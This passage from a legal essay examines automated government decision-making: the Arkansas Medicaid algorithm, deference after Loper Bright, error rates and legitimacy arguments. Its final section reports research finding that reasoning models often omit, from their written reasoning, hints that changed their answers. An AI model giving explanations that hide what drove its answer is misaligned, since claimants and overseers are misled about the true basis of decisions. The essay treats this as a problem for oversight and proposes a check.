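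Their main federal example is the "No Fly" list, under which people were mistaken for others with similar names and given no explanation. Even this example does not clearly show software replacing human judgment. Rahinah Ibrahim, an architect and academic, was put on the list by mistake in 2004 and spent ten years getting a court to say so. The judge called the mistake "no minor human error".

The Arkansas case has a closer federal connection that Calo and Citron do not discuss. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says the federal Medicaid agency approved the home-care programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours. After Griffen's ban, De Liban argued that nurses could set the hours again, but a federal official wrote in an email, reported by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such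 as professional discretion".

This partly supports Calo and Citron's argument, because it shows a federal agency insisting that a state give up discretion. But it also complicates their argument, because the federal agency was using its own policy judgment and considered the nurses' discretion a defect. An agency can have good reasons to restrict what its front-line staff decide, such as preventing unfair decisions.

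The cases support a narrower conclusion than a crisis of legitimacy for the whole administrative state. Legislatures delegate because they cannot manage the details of government themselves, so the relevant comparison is between an agency and a legislature. Arkansas's department did not understand its algorithm, but it could still replace the method within months, which a legislature would struggle to do for every programme it funds. The department's ignorance is a good reason to distrust its decisions about care hours, but it gives little reason to distrust the department's other work, and even less to distrust a federal agency that regulates aircraft.

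Calo and Citron do not want to abolish agencies. They blame much of the automation on legislatures that underfunded agencies, and they would not abandon the people who depend on those agencies.

### Deference after *Loper Bright*

Legal changes since 2021 have had more effect on the part of the argument about courts. Under *Chevron*, an agency's expertise was one reason for judges to accept its reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Calo and Citron could argue that an agency without expertise had not earned this deference. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024), a challenge by fishing companies to a federal rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the APA, which requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law", and wrote that agencies "have no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities".

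An agency therefore can't lose *Chevron* deference by automating badly, because courts no longer grant it. Courts can still give weight to an agency's reading of a statute under *Skidmore* if the reading is persuasive. If Congress has expressly left a choice to the agency, judges check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. They also review its findings of fact and policy judgments under the same APA standards as before. Congress can also still delegate power to agencies. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court kept the intelligible principle test and upheld a broad delegation under it.

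Most of what remains depends on an agency's ability to explain itself, which suits Calo and Citron's argument fairly well. Officials who do not know why a program reached its answer can offer a court little reasoning. The deference in *Mathews* also gives weight to officials' good-faith judgment that their procedures are fair, and they can hardly make that judgment about a program they do not understand.

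*Loper Bright* would have made little difference to the Arkansas litigation because it interprets the federal APA, while De Liban won on constitutional notice in one court and state rulemaking law in the other.

### Which tools an agency should adopt

Calo and Citron propose that agencies adopt a new tool if and only if it strengthens their claim to be better placed than the legislature to govern. The tool should add to officials' expertise, help them respond to change or let them treat people more as individuals, rather than only save money.

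Calo and Citron's main example is a computer model of a policy's likely effects. In 1959 the political economist Charles Lindblom argued that officials cannot work out the best policy in advance, because nobody can gather and process all the relevant information. Instead, he said, they "muddle through" by trying one limited change, watching what happens and adjusting. Calo and Citron think modern computers let officials work out more in advance. An agency could simulate an industry, compare several rules and see which one causes trouble elsewhere. Disease-control and weather agencies have long used models this way.

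Such a model differs from the Arkansas algorithm because building it takes knowledge of the subject and an official still decides what to do with the result. Calo and Citron acknowledge that models are not neutral, citing the computer game *SimCity*, which influenced urban planning although its design assumed that most government intervention in markets backfires. Officials may also trust a faulty model too readily.

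Calo and Citron admit that a defensible line between harmful automation and useful tools is hard to draw. Even plain automation can pass their test if it takes over routine work and gives staff more time for difficult cases. Florida and Michigan planned to cut staff instead, but another agency could buy similar software and keep its workers.

The test is hardest to apply when the qualities it protects conflict. Suppose Arkansas had found an accurate, well-tested algorithm that gave people with the same needs the same hours. The department would have gained expertise about what care people need, but its nurses would have lost discretion over who gets it. Calo and Citron do not say which should count for more. One workable answer would be for the algorithm to suggest the hours and for nurses to be able to change them if they gave written reasons, but the federal Medicaid agency had told Arkansas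 that nurses could not use their discretion to allocate hours.

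## The case that automation can satisfy or improve administrative law

Calo and Citron count officials' discretion among the reasons to trust an agency. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, sees that discretion as a danger that administrative law has long tried to contain, and he thinks software could contain it better. He first made the case with David Lehr, a researcher at the university, in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). The paper argued that agencies can lawfully use machine learning, and can sometimes let it make decisions without a person, if they are careful.

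To learn from past data, a program needs someone to give it an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximize or minimize. A pipeline regulator might tell it to miss as few dangerous pipelines as possible. Courts have accepted far vaguer instructions from Congress, such as to act in the "public interest", as an intelligible principle. Coglianese and Lehr reason that a goal precise enough for a computer must therefore qualify too.

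*Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) is a harder precedent for Coglianese and Lehr. The Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. If Congress may not give such power to private people, it might seem even less able to give it to a machine. Coglianese and Lehr answer that private parties are a problem because they have interests of their own, which a program lacks. Officials also choose the program's objective, can reject its output and can switch it off. They compare the program to a measuring instrument. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) once relied on a private company's measurements of radio audiences when it limited how many stations one owner could have, and a federal appeals court allowed this because the commission still decided what served the public interest.

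Coglianese and Lehr expect most due process cases to depend on how often the program is wrong, since under the *Mathews* test the money it saves counts in the government's favour. Developers can estimate the error rate before launch by running the program on test cases. Coglianese and Lehr found no clear limit on the rate courts will tolerate. In *Mathews* the reversal rate was 3.3 percent, which the Court considered low, and a later court accepted 4.4 percent. Another called 18.96 percent a "slight" risk, while a dissenting Supreme Court justice called 11.67 percent high. Coglianese and Lehr think a program with an error rate below 5 percent would probably pass. They concede, in a parenthesis, that *Goldberg* might rule out machine learning for state welfare benefits, where Citron found most of her examples.

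In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) went further and argued that automation could serve the aims of administrative law better than officials do. A program applies the objective it was given, while thousands of employees can drift from what a statute requires. The program may also be more expert than they are. The Department of Veterans Affairs adopted an algorithm to predict which veterans were at high risk of suicide, and one of its psychiatrists said trained medical experts were "no good at it".

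But Coglianese worries that an automated state would lack empathy, a concern he and Lehr had raised briefly in 2017. People want someone to listen to them when the government decides something important about their lives, and the *Mathews* test gives almost no weight to that. He suggests that courts define a right to human empathy rather than a right to a human decision, which he thinks would preserve human errors. He also hopes that automation will give staff more time to talk to people, but that depends on agencies keeping the staff. It is also unclear how much a sympathetic conversation would help a disabled person if the official could not change her care hours.

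The two sides are partly talking about different software. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, separates worries that earlier technology also raised, such as error and poor oversight of vendors, from those specific to AI, such as opacity. Colorado's decision tables and Michigan's averaging formula are older technology. Neither learned from data to meet a stated objective, so their failures do not refute Coglianese and Lehr's argument, which does not defend these systems either. The Arkansas algorithm is a better test of that argument. Its author, Brant Fries, testified that statistical software had searched thousands of possibilities for what best explained why one person costs more than another.

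### Understanding the tool

Coglianese thinks an agency can rely on a program without knowing why it reached a particular answer. An inspector who fines a food company for storing fish too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but not explain how it works. Similarly, an agency could describe the algorithm in general terms, disclose its objective and show that it performs at least as well as the existing process. Courts already defer to agencies on complex science. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted a nuclear regulator's assumption that long-term storage of radioactive waste would have no environmental impact.

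Calo and Citron reply that an objective function is not an instruction to an official, and that passing the delegation test does not fulfill the purpose of delegating. Their reply is good because an official told to serve the public interest can ask what that means for someone whose situation nobody anticipated, while a program built to predict cost will only predict cost. The delegation test is also so easy to pass that passing it is little evidence that an agency knows its subject.

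The thermometer comparison works when there is an independent way to find the right answer. An inspector can check one thermometer against another, but no instrument measures how many hours of help an amputee needs. The best available check is the judgment of people who know the work. Coglianese accepts this in a footnote on testing, where he suggests that officials decide a random sample of cases alongside the program and that panels of experts examine the cases where the two disagree. An agency that has dismissed its experts, or let them forget the rules, cannot run that test again when conditions change.

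So an agency can keep its expertise without being able to explain every output, as long as its staff can recognise a bad one. An agency could test this by altering some of the program's answers, mixing them with the real ones and counting how many its officials catch. Staff would fail if they missed, for example, an amputee recorded as having no foot problems. Coglianese and Lehr share some of this concern, warning that senior officials may not understand critical details of an algorithm, while junior analysts make choices about it without realising how far the effects reach.

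The Constitution may require less understanding than this. The FCC charges telecommunications companies to subsidise service for rural and poor customers, and a private nonprofit company estimates how much the subsidies will cost. Opponents complained that the commission rubber-stamped the estimates. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the complaint because an agency may take recommendations from a private party if they cannot take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". By that reasoning, an agency could approve everything a vendor's program recommended without unlawfully delegating its power, even if its staff had a strong automation bias.

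The Court also relied on facts that would not hold for many software projects. The company may not make policy and must ask the FCC whenever a rule is unclear. Anyone who objects to the company's actions can have the FCC review the matter from scratch. Colorado's programmers, by contrast, settled unclear points of welfare law in code that officials did not read. A vendor that fills gaps in policy does more than the FCC's company was allowed to do, so the ruling gives it less protection.

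### Who is entitled to decide

In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, the philosophers of technology Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) object to an assumption shared by everyone in this dispute, that good decisions help to justify an agency's power. They argue that this confuses how well someone uses power with whether they are entitled to it. If you are a careful investor and your friend wastes money, you would manage her finances better than she does, but that gives you no right to manage them. They criticise Calo and Citron for treating expertise as a source of legitimacy. The objection applies equally to Coglianese's hopes for accuracy.

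This criticism is only partly fair to Calo and Citron. In their account, experts hold power because an elected legislature grants it to them for their expertise, not simply because they know more. Stone and Mittelstadt themselves assume that power already held legitimately needs no new justification.

Their objection is stronger against vendors. Their example is COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk posed by people awaiting trial. It gave the company behind it influence over who stays in jail. No public process had granted that influence, and making the program more accurate would not change that.

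Stone and Mittelstadt look cautiously to democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over how such systems are designed and used. This gives Citron's proposals for public comment and review boards a purpose beyond catching errors. But public comment falls well short of equal influence, because an agency can answer every objection and still adopt its original plan.

### How often people get it wrong

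Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, start from the errors and biases of human officials, with good reason. Coglianese cites a 2011 study of the fifteen most active judges in one Social Security office that hears disability claims. One judge granted fewer than 10 percent of claims and another more than 90 percent. Three judges granted no more than 30 percent, and three others more than 70 percent.

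These grant rates imply a minimum amount of error if the judges received similar cases and each case had one right answer. Given the same 100 claims, the strictest judge would grant fewer than 10 and the most generous more than 90, so they would disagree about more than 80. One of them would be wrong each time, so their 200 decisions would include more than 80 mistakes, an error rate above 40 percent. No court that Coglianese and Lehr discuss treated a rate that high as acceptable.

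However, those two judges are the extremes of one office, just as Arkansas and Michigan are probably among the worst examples of software. Comparing the worst judge with a good program is as unfair as comparing a good nurse with the Arkansas algorithm. But Haim (2024) reports in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence* that many other systems with huge caseloads are also inconsistent, so the result depends on who hears the case.

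Software can remove this kind of luck, but a bad rule in a program affects every claimant it covers. A harsh judge harms only the people who come before that judge, and another official may correct the decision on appeal. But programmers can correct a bad rule for all claimants at once, which is much easier than changing the habits of a thousand judges.

Colorado got more food-stamp decisions wrong after it automated than it had under the old process. A well-tested program would not necessarily do worse than people, but Colorado's experience shows that an agency cannot justify a new system merely by pointing out that its staff make mistakes.

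Coglianese's trial would settle the question for a particular system by having officials and the program decide the same randomly chosen cases. Experts reviewing the disagreements should not know which answer came from the program. The agency should also publish wrongful denials separately from wrongful payments, because a single error rate doesn't show how the system trades one against the other.

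Coglianese and Lehr explain that an agency can often set a cost ratio, which specifies how bad one kind of mistake is compared with the other. Suppose an agency counts a wrongful payment as three times as bad as a wrongful denial. If a claimant is 70 percent likely to be eligible, the expected harm is 0.3 × 3, or 0.9, from paying her and 0.7 × 1, or 0.7, from denying her. The program will therefore deny her, although she probably qualifies. It will also deny everyone else whose chance of being eligible is below 75 percent.

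An agency short of money can build its own interest into the ratio, even though the program has no self-interest. Coglianese and Lehr ask who should have the power to set the ratio and whether the public should be involved. Citron's 2008 argument suggests that an agency should publish the ratio and invite comments before using it, because it settles thousands of future cases.

### Courts and internal rules

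Courts can stop an unlawful system, but they are slow. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), a federal trial court ruled that Tennessee's process for deciding who qualifies for Medicaid had violated the Medicaid statute, due process and disability law. The state's software sometimes put people in the wrong household or failed to load the right data. The plaintiffs had sued in 2020, so people who depended on Medicaid waited more than four years for the ruling.

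Haim doubts that lawsuits or statutes can do much better. Courts review agencies sporadically and focus on individual errors, while legislators cannot predict which safeguards will work. He points to Social Security disability claims, where repeated reforms and court cases achieved little and the improvements came from inside the agency. He therefore favors "internal law", the rules and procedures by which an agency manages its own work. An agency would keep testing and updating a program after launch. It would also plan how staff and software should work together, since requiring a person's involvement does not ensure that the person adds anything.

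Haim leaves open whether an algorithm that binds an agency's staff is internal guidance or a rule that needs public comment. In *Consumers' Research*, it did not matter how often the agency accepted the company's advice, but courts look at how often an agency follows its own policy when they decide whether it has made a rule, as in the telephone case that Citron cites. An agency whose staff almost always accept the program's answer could therefore win a challenge over delegation but lose one over rulemaking.

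The weakness of internal law is that it relies on the agency that made the mistake. Idaho's officials knew their budget tool needed recalculating but did not recalculate it, and they never checked how many people had received too little. Haim recognises that staff may resist internal controls and that an agency's incentives may work against them. He still sees a role for outside law, including requirements to disclose how systems work.

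The White House budget office has tried to make internal controls compulsory. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, including systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. It required federal agencies to test these systems before use, assess their likely impact, monitor them, train the staff who oversee them and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using any noncompliant system, though their chief AI officers could grant waivers.

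These requirements resemble several of Citron's proposals from 2008. But the memorandum does not govern the state agencies that ran the systems in Arkansas, Michigan and Tennessee, and people generally cannot sue an agency for ignoring a budget-office memorandum. Such memoranda are also easy to change, and M-25-21 replaced one that the previous administration had issued only a year earlier. A statute or binding regulation would be harder to adopt, but claimants could enforce it.

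### Reasons written by a language model

Officials in Arkansas could not explain their algorithm. Language models create a different problem because they readily generate explanations, true or not. ProPublica (2026) reported in *Government by AI?* that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. Its top lawyer told staff that the department wanted "good enough" rules.

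An agency head does not have to write a rule personally, and staff have long drafted rules for others to sign, but the agency must take responsibility for the result. Coglianese and Lehr cite *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), a case about computer models in which a federal appeals court insisted that the agency, not the computer, must keep "ultimate responsibility for the policy decision". A model's draft can therefore become the agency's reason if an official with authority checks it against the evidence and adopts it, but an official who signs it without reading it has exercised no judgment of her own.

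When an agency issues a general rule, the public can judge the published argument on its merits, however the agency produced it. A person who has lost benefits needs more than a plausible argument, because she has to know what to contest. If the model's decision was based on one reason and its written explanation gave another, she could disprove the written reason without addressing the real one.

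Experiments show that a model's explanation can leave out something that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When the models changed their answers to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. The percentages may be different for newer models, or for benefit claims rather than test questions, but they are low enough that an agency should not assume a model's explanation is accurate.

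An agency can check whether the stated reason for a model's recommendation affected the result. Suppose a model recommends cutting a homeless woman's food stamps, with the explanation that she does not count as homeless because she stayed with her sister. An official can remove the stay from her file and run the case again. If the recommendation does not change, the stay probably did not decide the case, and the agency should not give it as the reason in her notice.
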